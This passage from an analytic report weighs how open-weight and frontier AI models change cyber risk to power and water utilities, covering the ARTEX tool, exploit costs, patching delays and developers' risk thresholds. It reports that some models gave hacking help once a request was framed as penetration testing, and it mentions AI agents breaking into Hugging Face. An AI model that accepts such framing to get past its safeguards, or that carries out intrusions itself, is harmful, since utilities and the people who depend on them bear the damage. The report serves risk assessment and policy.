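Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. KrASIA adds that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai can enforce such limits on its own service, but not on people who have since downloaded the model, so the arrangement added about two weeks to the delay.

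Withdrawing a tool doesn't stop its spread once many people have copied it. ARTEX's author took it off GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. Withdrawal failed for the same reason after the 2017 leak of the NSA's exploits.

### What still limits someone with an open-weight model

**Hardware and running costs** are a modest obstacle. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what the best gaming graphics cards hold. jyn, a software developer, thinks almost anyone with some savings could still run it day and night. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were at most a year behind the best models. An attacker can also rent a computer or buy access from a company that hosts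 the model, but either option leaves a payment trail.

Renting an open model is cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. The testing company Vals found a similar cost gap, according to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report by The Geek. An attack on Vals's simulated company networks cost $2–3 with a DeepSeek model and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, and Daybreak, an OpenAI system open only to trusted partners, completed 81%.

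Exploits cost more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. That is the entire budget of an OC1 operation and a tenth of the budget of an OC2 operation. The exploits fall short of the "elite" standard because the victim has to click on something and because the published fix had already revealed the flaw.

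**Skill in directing agents** matters more than money. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's 32-step attack and then stalled. An expert might spot the problem and get it moving again, but a novice would probably be stuck. Packaged tools reduce this difficulty by dividing the work among several agents, but they don't remove it. Amazon could not verify the successes that ARTEX agents claimed outside its decoys, and a user who can't tell a real password from an invented one will waste a lot of time.

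**The rest of the operation** requires more than access to a model. Attackers also need servers that investigators cannot trace to them, a way to control infected machines, and, if they want money, a way to collect it. ARTEX supplies the control system. Criminals already sell much of the rest, so this obstacle mostly stops people without criminal contacts. Someone who only wants to open a valve at an exposed waterworks needs fewer of these things.

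### Who is using these tools

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by 25 June, weeks at most after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language criminal forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. The account comes from one consultant, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security. Forum posts are evidence of interest, but posters may exaggerate or be selling something.

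ARTEX provides better evidence, because investigators could examine servers that attackers controlled. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on these servers, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models. The Flash models had no observable guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. The targets included energy and health care. However, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, the advisory names no hospital or government department that attackers are confirmed to have breached this way.

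Developers mainly see misuse of their own models, so the preference for Chinese models makes threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a less reliable measure of adoption. If most ARTEX users prefer DeepSeek, a fall in reported misuse of Claude or GPT could just mean that attackers have switched models.

Some of the figures about ARTEX need care:

- Attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer networks through the software firm ConnectWise. Several outlets treated this as the number breached. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised, about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.
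- Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Nobody knows how many belong to criminals.
- Some attackers gained high-level access within three hours, but IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the FBI presented this as the fastest case rather than the average.

### Do novices gain most, or experts?

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records. RAND's trial and the Hack The Box contest also suggest that AI helps less skilled attackers, as do RAND's later tests of agents, which needed almost no human skill.

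The other view is that experts gain most, because they can tell good output from bad and already have the rest of an operation in place. Skilled groups carried out several of the best-documented ARTEX campaigns. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and the security firm CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, also used ARTEX. Travis Lanham of the security firm Armadin told Axios that GLM-5.2 could help intruders move through a network and chain exploits as an elite human attacker would.

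Neither set of cases settles how fast new capabilities reach less skilled attackers. Nobody has published how skilled the South Korean gang was beforehand, and the fact that seven people attacked 90 organisations is as much evidence of speed as of new ability. Security firms also put more effort into tracking state groups than amateurs, whose failures attract no attention. The Vapor Panda figures are unreliable too, since iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations and The Vanguard USA reports about 140.

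Part of the disagreement over which attackers AI helps most is about what "most" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices each make one attempt a year, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 2%. Their successes rise from 1 to 20. Suppose also that 20 skilled groups succeed in a quarter of their attempts, and AI lets each group make 60 attempts a year instead of 20. Their successes rise from 100 to 300. The novices' successes grow twentyfold and the skilled groups' only threefold, but the skilled groups account for 200 of the 219 extra intrusions.

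For infrastructure, motive matters as well as the number of intrusions. Most skilled criminals want money and many avoid causing blackouts, so the 19 extra novice intrusions could include more attempts at sabotage than the 200 by skilled criminals.

### A timeline for one capability

Suppose a developer's new model can carry out a whole attack on a small utility, from the first intrusion to the loss of service. The model first shows this ability in month 0. Selected partners get access in month 2, and the public gets access, with safeguards, in month 3. An open-weight model with the same ability follows in month 9, six months after the public release. That six-month lag matches the measurements, but the other numbers are invented.

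| Attackers | Route | First use | Months of use by month 24 | Extra successful attacks a month | Total extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC5 | Stolen weights or a partner's access | Month 2 | 22 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| OC3 | Stolen accounts and evasion of safeguards | Month 5 | 19 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| OC2 | Open-weight model, then a packaged tool, then practice | Month 11 | 13 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The OC5 rate is very low because the leading states need no help, and the OC2 rate is the highest because there are so many OC2 hackers. OC2 attackers get new capabilities last but still cause about three-quarters of the 8.4 extra attacks.

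Now lengthen one delay at a time by three months:

| Delay that grows by three months | Extra attacks avoided by month 24 |
|---|---|
| OC5 steals the model | 0.003 |
| OC3 gets round the safeguards | 0.3 |
| An open-weight equal appears | 1.5 |
| OC2 gets a tool and learns to use it | 1.5 |

A month of either of the last two delays has the same effect, because OC2 hackers must wait through both before they can use the capability. But the open-weight lag is much longer, and a handful of companies determine it. The final delay is already short and may shrink further. ARTEX accepts new models as they come out, so a tool may already be available when the next open-weight model is released. If OC2 hackers could use that model immediately, in month 9, they would carry out one more successful attack.

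The result depends on how much harm each group of attackers does. If the OC2 and OC3 rates were swapped, as they might be for ransomware against hospitals, three more months of effective safeguards would prevent 1.5 attacks, while three more months of open-weight lag would prevent only 0.3. An OC5 attack would have to do 500 times as much damage as an OC2 attack before three months at the OC5 level mattered as much as three months at the OC2 level. The example also assumes constant rates, although defenders will be patching in the meantime.

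In this example, safeguards on proprietary models can delay an OC3 group by at most four months, because the group can download an equally capable open-weight model in month 9. If those safeguards were perfect, a longer open-weight lag would delay both OC3 and OC2 groups.

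## How much of the added risk do defenders offset?

The two-year timeline for attacks on small utilities did not account for fixes made in the meantime. An AI system that finds software flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for defenders to patch. How much this reduces the added risk depends mostly on how quickly power stations and waterworks install the patches.

### One skill, two uses

A company checking its own program and an intruder trying to break in do the same work until they find a flaw. The company then patches it, while the intruder writes an exploit. The company has the source code, and one patch can protect every customer, but the intruder needs only one flaw that the company missed or that a customer hasn't patched.

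Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if one of the thousand is missing from the million. The chance of that depends on whether the two systems find the same things. Suppose that 1,001,000 weaknesses exist and the attacker's thousand are a random sample:

chance that at least one is still open = 1 − (1,000,000 ÷ 1,001,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

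If the weaker system finds only weaknesses that the stronger one also finds, the chance is zero. Real systems probably fall in between, since both tend to find the easy flaws first.

Over the long run, developers could use AI to catch flaws before they sell a program, which would leave attackers less to find. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it expects this. But it also warns of a dangerous interim in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. That interim could last decades at utilities that keep their equipment that long. Even the long run may not be safer, because AI also helps developers write more code, and more complicated code, for defenders to protect.

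### Lohn's eighteen arguments

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that attackers do, and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. The first table summarises the arguments for defence.

| Defenders' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| They design the network | Gives small organisations expert help in setting up defences | Attackers could trick a defensive AI into harmful changes |
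| They can limit damage in advance | Spots dangerous dependencies in large systems | Replaces people and manual controls that serve as a fallback |
| They can watch everything on the network | Investigates alerts day and night | Attackers could disguise their activity from the AI |
| They can use all the computing power they can afford | Runs larger models than an intruder could run unnoticed | Attackers can do some work, such as searching open-source code, on their own machines |
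| Attackers must pass every layer of defence | Runs more layers at once | Makes more attempts, and may pass each layer faster |
| They outnumber attackers and share discoveries | Spreads each discovery faster | Brings in new attackers |
| Attacks take time | Has little effect | Shortens preparation |
| Attackers risk retaliation | Helps trace attacks, and may make errors that attackers fear | Makes attackers harder to identify |
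| Most attacks are illegal | Has little direct effect | Has little direct effect, though people may get used to attacks |

The second table covers the arguments for offence.

| Attackers' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Allows more attempts in the same time | More failures give defenders more clues |
| They choose the target | Picks out weak and lucrative victims | Leaves fewer weak victims |
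| They choose the moment | Reacts faster to a new flaw | Speeds up patching, which has more room to improve |
| They choose the goal | Explains unfamiliar systems, such as industrial controls | Helps defenders less, since they already know their own systems |
| Targets are easy to find | Has little effect | Helps defenders find attackers |
| Defenders must keep systems running | Speeds up attacks while limits on downtime stay the same | Tests patches for side effects |
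| Defenders need more approvals | Speeds up attacks while approvals stay slow | Answers officials' technical questions |
| Many programs share the same mistake | Repeats its own habits in all the code it writes | Can vary its designs on request |
| Many systems depend on one component | Adds components and complexity | Maps the dependencies |

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to who benefits. He calls his assessments preliminary and doesn't weight the arguments. Counting them would be a mistake, because they overlap and some matter far more than others.

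His analysis also depends on how good AI gets. Assistants that make mistakes mostly speed up skilled attackers and defenders. Reliable agents could carry out standard security advice, which is tedious rather than difficult, for organisations that neglect it. If everyone had expert-level AI, attackers could still often succeed, unless defenders had already found most of the flaws.

He argued in 2025 that writing patches was rarely the main delay and that installing them usually took much longer. He therefore expected AI to help defenders most by testing updates and predicting their side effects. The events of 2026 fit his view, although they also revealed a delay before installation, because people struggle to check and fix so many flaws.

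### What defenders found with Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. None of them runs a power grid or a water system, though utilities use some of these companies' software in their offices. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

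In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The table gives its count of serious flaws up to 22 May.

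| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic says this is because many reports were recent, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

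Companies fixing their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. All these totals come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but the share of findings that people confirmed as real, about 90%, is some evidence that most aren't false alarms.

In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects that Anthropic left other networks exposed by keeping most of its findings secret. However, publishing a flaw before a patch exists would alert attackers when most users could do little about it. The industry convention is to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

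### How quickly attackers follow

Once a flaw is public, attackers and defenders race to use the same information. On 21 October 2026 the FBI, NSA and CISA told organisations to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with help from AI. By the next day Cloudflare had recorded millions of attempts to exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). The count includes failed attempts, so it shows how fast attackers moved but not how many systems they entered.

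Defenders were slower. PHP patching took down the NSA's own classified network on 17 November, 27 days after the warning, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. If one of the agencies that issued the warning was still dealing with the consequences then, a small utility would probably need longer.

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had published about 100,000 software flaws that year, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026). A utility that could identify those flaws in advance would have a manageable patching job. But the figure counts only known attacks, and GLM-5.3's cheap exploits for Firefox suggest that it will rise as AI makes exploits cheaper.

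### Why patches reach infrastructure late

Some plants can't get patches because the supplier no longer supports their equipment. FedScoop's *Floppy disks and aging software* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found most of the country's air traffic systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. Spare parts for these systems are running out, and the technicians who understand them are retiring. One flight system still in use dates from the 1990s.

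Even supported equipment may have to stop for an update. Air traffic systems and many power and water plants run around the clock, so operators save updates for planned shutdowns. They also have to test patches first, so a plant can follow good practice and still be months behind on updates.

Small utilities often have nobody to patch their systems. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, warned in SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge* that many organisations lack the staff to apply patches, however many flaws AI finds. But Lohn thinks that in the long run, widely available expert AI could make small organisations harder to attack than large ones, since they have fewer systems to defend.

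Some of the help that small utilities rely on is shrinking. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that CISA has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that new technology allowed the agency to do its job anyway, but did not name the technology.

Suppliers with standing remote access create a problem that a utility can't patch. A firm that maintains pumps or batteries at many sites may be able to log in to all of them, so an intruder who steals its credentials could too. The ARTEX attackers who went through ConnectWise reached many of its customers' networks.

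### What a head start is worth

Open-weight models reach the hacking ability of the best closed models after roughly four to seven months. During that time, defenders with early access can fix flaws before most attackers can find them. If they fix half of the exposed systems in every period of a fixed length, then:

share still exposed = 0.5^(months elapsed ÷ months needed to fix half)

The two speeds in this table are invented. The first might suit a well-staffed company, and the second a small utility.

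| Time to fix half the systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The slow group would need about 28 months to get down to 20%. Delaying attackers enough to extend the head start from seven months to ten would still protect about 10 more of every 100 systems in each group.

Defenders can't start installing a patch until it is available, which may be long after they get the AI model. If suppliers took three months to produce the patches, a seven-month head start would leave only four months to install them, and the exposed shares would be 40% and 79%.

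The same figures show how much of the added risk defenders offset. Suppose that AI triples the chance that an attack on an exposed system succeeds, that attacks on fixed systems always fail, and that every system was exposed at the start. Without any fixes, the risk would triple. The risk after fixes is three times the exposed share:

| Time to fix half the systems | Risk after 4 months, compared with the start | Risk after 7 months |
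|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |
| 12 months | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |

After four months the fast group has offset about 90% of the added risk, and the slow group about 30%. After seven months the fast group faces less risk than before AI, while the slow group still faces twice the original risk.

These results assume that attackers choose targets at random, but Lohn's list includes attackers' freedom to choose the weakest. If a gang can attack 20 utilities a year and 40 of 100 remain exposed, it can find 20 targets by scanning the internet. The utilities that fixed their systems are safer, but total harm doesn't fall until fewer than 20 remain exposed. If the two groups are the same size, the slow one accounts for about 77% of the systems still exposed after seven months, so attacks would increasingly fall on the operators least able to cope.

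The head start also does nothing against a state that already has an equally capable AI model or its own stock of exploits.

### When the patch causes the outage

In mid-November 2026, outages disrupted Americans' flights, Outlook email and some JPMorgan Chase services within about a week. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that officials repeatedly cited patching and ruled out hacking as the likely cause. Several members of Congress went further and blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

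Of these outages, only the NSA's had a public, explicit link to AI, according to Mother Jones. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after the PHP patches. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said neither cyber activity nor AI was involved, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. CBS News reported that the aviation shutdown began with routine telecommunications maintenance that overwhelmed old routers. Clayton told Congress the outages were separate events, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks*.

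Still, people who install patches are under real pressure. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov of the firm A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Faulty updates caused outages before this wave too, and one from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024.

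For infrastructure, a threat model should count these outages as a cost of defence. Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of stopping a plant:

| Updates per year | Chance of at least one outage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 52 | 41% |

A manager who puts the chance of a successful attack at 5% a year might sensibly refuse weekly updates that could themselves cause outages. But staff can schedule an update for a quiet night and undo it if it fails, while an attacker can strike during a heatwave and try to stop them from recovering.

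### Defences that work without a patch

Anthropic advises defenders to strengthen protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. The three agencies gave similar advice about PHP, telling organisations that couldn't install the fixes to take affected systems offline. The table relates such measures to the four factors of the risk formula.

| Measure | Factor it mainly lowers | Main limit |
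|---|---|---|
| Separating the office network from the control network | Chance of success | The separating equipment can have flaws too |
| Taking controllers off the public internet | Attempts and chance of success | Staff and suppliers may need remote access |
| Requiring a second proof of identity at login | Chance of success | Some exploits bypass the login |
| Keeping logs and watching for intruders | Chance of success | Small utilities lack the staff |
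| Tracing and arresting attackers | Number of actors and attempts | Many live beyond the reach of the police |
| Manual operation | Harm | Crews have to stay in practice |
| Offline backups | Harm | They restore data, not damaged machines |
| Spare equipment | Harm, by shortening the outage | Large transformers are expensive and made to order |

Measures that reduce the harm from a successful attack have an advantage over the others, because they still work if an analyst has underestimated what AI can do. In the invented attack on a town's power, the expected harm was $108 million a year. An AI system that always got through to OT would raise it tenfold, to $1.08 billion. If crews could then restore power by hand in a tenth of the time, and the harm from each successful attack fell in proportion, the expected harm would return to $108 million a year.

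The breakers that Ukrainian crews closed by hand and the full water tower in Minnesota give some support to this, but those attacks were local. In a larger attack, many utilities would need the same spare parts and specialists at once, and someone would have to decide who gets them first. Faulhaber points out that CISA coordinates the American response to a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies. He recommends a physical operations centre where the agencies could work together, since an attack might also disrupt the networks they use to communicate.

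## When should an estimate change what developers and governments do?

Manual operation and offline backups are useful whatever AI can do, so a utility can plan them without estimating AI risk. Withholding an AI model needs a stronger reason, because it also keeps the model from programmers, hospitals and the people who defend networks. Developers and governments therefore need rules for deciding when the danger justifies withholding a model.

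### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for harm

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer must take specified precautions. For example, a company might restrict access to any model that can write working zero-day exploits by itself. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, such as an extra $1 billion of damage a year.

A developer can check a capability threshold by testing the model. To check a risk threshold, it must also estimate the rest of the threat model, from the number of willing attackers to the strength of the defences. This is probably the main reason most companies use capability thresholds. In the worm study, disagreement about attackers' willingness and skill moved the estimated baseline chance of a major worm from 4% to 38% a year. A company whose release date depended on such an estimate could be tempted to choose a convenient one.

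Risk estimates can still help decide where to set a capability threshold. For example, Halstead and Righetti estimate the added worm damage in their elite-exploit scenario at $1–10 billion a year. A regulator that would accept at most $1 billion a year should require precautions for models that reach that level of ability, while one that would accept $20 billion need not. Developers would then only have to test whether a model has reached that level, although someone would have to repeat the estimate as defences and attackers change.

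### What the rules require

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, compared the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published. The table condenses three of them and adds California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

| Rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
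| OpenAI, Critical | The model writes working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks; no risk level attached |
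| California, SB 53 | One incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm. But it does not define "severe scale" in dollars or lives.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold and California's $1 billion threshold specify how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. A $200 billion disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening each year would meet OpenAI's definition, but a certain loss of $1 billion every year would not, although the expected yearly damage is the same.

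Attacks on infrastructure can fall between the two figures. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, more than California's figure and far less than OpenAI's. The $10 billion grid attacks that GovAI considers more useful for setting thresholds are also in this range. The loss of one town's water would probably meet neither definition unless people died.

California's law also covers less than you might expect from its dollar figure. If criminals used AI to write an exploit but broke into a power company themselves, the attack would apparently fall outside the law's definition, because people would be directing it. Halstead and Righetti studied this kind of misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are closer to what the law describes.

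The law lets large developers choose their own thresholds, which they must publish and follow. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks.

Companies have kept changing their rules. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

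Some developers had no rules to change. When Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) had promised a framework but not published one, and DeepSeek had not promised one. Those two companies later made the open-weight models that feature most in the evidence on how hacking abilities spread.

### Vague words and moving baselines

Jackson and colleagues criticise the AI companies for concentrating on novel attacks. This focus is a serious problem for infrastructure, because the attackers who hit American water systems in 2026 used known weaknesses. A model could help many more people carry out such attacks while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level.

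They also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", because companies can interpret them as they like. Microsoft, for instance, sets its High level at "meaningful uplift" to low- or medium-skilled attackers, including for attacks on critical infrastructure. The start-up Magic's policy is more specific. It applies if a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of "breaking critical infrastructure". In RAND's terms, that is one person with an OC3 budget. A tester could build a trial around this threshold after deciding what "substantial" and "breaking" mean.

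Many companies also compare a new model with earlier AI, which can hide a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each model raises the risk by 20% over its predecessor, and the company considers a 20% increase acceptable. After five models, the risk is about 2.5 times the original, although no single release broke the rule. Comparing each model with a baseline fixed at a particular date would reveal the increase.

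Their objection to yes-or-no cut-offs is less convincing. Probabilities are the right way to express the evidence, but a company must eventually release a model or hold it back, so it needs a cut-off.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began to plan as though every new model could reach a "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

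OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High ability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ability, which could open unprecedented ones. Under the framework, a model with High ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development, because staff could misuse it, thieves could steal it, or the model could do damage itself.

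On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it described the evidence as preliminary. By then the company had paused its largest planned round of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

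OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, while paying ChatGPT users would get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI therefore released most of the model's abilities widely and restricted those it thought most dangerous.

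The rating did not require proof that Astra could do everything in the definition. Treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule out the danger is sensible, since a false alarm causes some delay and a missed danger could do much more harm. Astra's later success against AISI's hardened simulated network makes a false alarm look less likely in this case. But as models outgrow the available tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger for almost any new model, and the standard will no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

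The rating also did not require any estimate of how many people would misuse Astra, what they could do without it, or how much damage they would cause. Those estimates would have helped OpenAI weigh the protection its limits provide, which lasts only until a similar open-weight model appears, against the downside of refusing advanced help to a utility's own security staff.

OpenAI also had to work out its response while it was already handling the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the company had not yet decided what to do about Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes much fuller procedures, under which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches outsiders. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under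 the tighter standards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, so the final check is still internal.

### Berkeley's proposal

Jackson and colleagues want developers to connect thresholds to a risk model. An analyst would write a threshold in words, break it into measurable parts, and link the parts in a Bayesian network like SaferAI's. The network would then estimate the chance that an AI model had crossed the threshold.

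Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or when it rapidly shifts the threat landscape. They divide the threshold into six areas: reconnaissance, finding flaws, writing exploits, stealing passwords, improving code and processes, and social engineering (manipulating people). The network for their case study on phishing, a type of social engineering, would include the email's credibility, the attacker's skill, how often filters catch such emails, and how quickly defenders adapt.

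The evidence for these parts is mixed. In an experiment the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written, about as many as for human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms. Combining these results for 1,000 emails shows why the network needs both attackers and defenders:

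| Emails | Clicks per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 120 |
| AI-written, no AI filter | 540 |
| AI-written, half the recipients have the filter | 277 |
| AI-written, every recipient has the filter | 15 |

On these figures, the filter would have to cover about 80% of recipients to bring clicks back to 120. A filter would probably do worse in practice than in an experiment, because attackers can rewrite an email until it gets through. The table also leaves out the number of emails, which AI could increase.

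An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. As with extortion cases, the rise alone does not show how much AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues present the case study as a demonstration of the method, not a definitive threshold.

### Extending the method to infrastructure

A network model of phishing can stop at the point where someone gives up a password. A model of an attack on a water utility would also have to include the barriers to operational technology (OT), how well the intruder understands the plant, and how long crews need to restore service. Such models should treat large power companies and small waterworks separately, since an average of the two would not describe either accurately.

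The main difficulty would be data, because only a few dozen cases of sabotage are on record, compared with over a million phishing attacks a quarter. Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks have helped analysts study rare accidents, such as ship collisions and fires or explosions that spread through industrial plants. Those analysts start with expert judgement and adjust it as evidence arrives.

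One way to do this is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think intruders get from the office network to the controls in 5% of attempts, and an analyst gives that judgement the weight of 20 cases, or 1 success in 20. Utilities then hire testers to make ten attempts, and three succeed:

new estimate = (1 + 3) ÷ (20 + 10) = 13%

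Ten tests would more than double the estimate. Only operators can authorise such tests on real plants, so a developer could not collect this evidence alone. Testers would also have to stop before causing harm, so the last steps, from control of the equipment to loss of service, would have to be estimated using simulators and judgement.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a finished network against events that were not used to build it. An analyst could give a network that models attacks on infrastructure only the evidence available in June 2026, then check the probability it assigned to the wave of attacks on water systems that July. A high probability in one test would not prove the network right, but a very low one would be a reason to look for a missing attack route. Analysts would also have to keep reviewing the network's structure, because a network built before AI agents could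 run whole attacks might lack the parts needed to describe them.

### Two ways to release a dangerous model

A threshold must lead to some action. In their first survey, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters to compare two policies for a model that had reached the elite-exploit level, with unrestricted open-weight release as the baseline.

Under the proprietary policy, users could access the model only through the company's own service, which had refusals and other safeguards. Respondents were to assume that five testers could not find a way around all the safeguards in a week, but ten testers could in two months.

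The head-start policy would give an unrestricted version of the model to Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards. After four months the company would release the model's weights publicly, without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would lower the chance of a worm causing over $10 billion of damage. Some respondents expected only a small reduction, and opinions differed so much that Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which policy was better.

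Even a policy that reduces the risk only slightly could be worthwhile. The median expert put the chance of such a worm in 2026 at 41% under unrestricted release. Cutting that chance by a tenth, or about four percentage points, would prevent roughly $400 million a year in expected damage if the worm would do $10 billion of damage. With the superforecasters' estimate of 15%, the same proportional cut would prevent about $150 million.

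Respondents raised different doubts about each policy. A company can look for suspicious use of its own service, but a criminal asking about a flaw may look just like a researcher. Many respondents also feared that skilled groups would steal a proprietary model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Several thought a four-month head start for defenders was too short because they have so many systems to protect, and some thought the later open release would undo most of the benefit.

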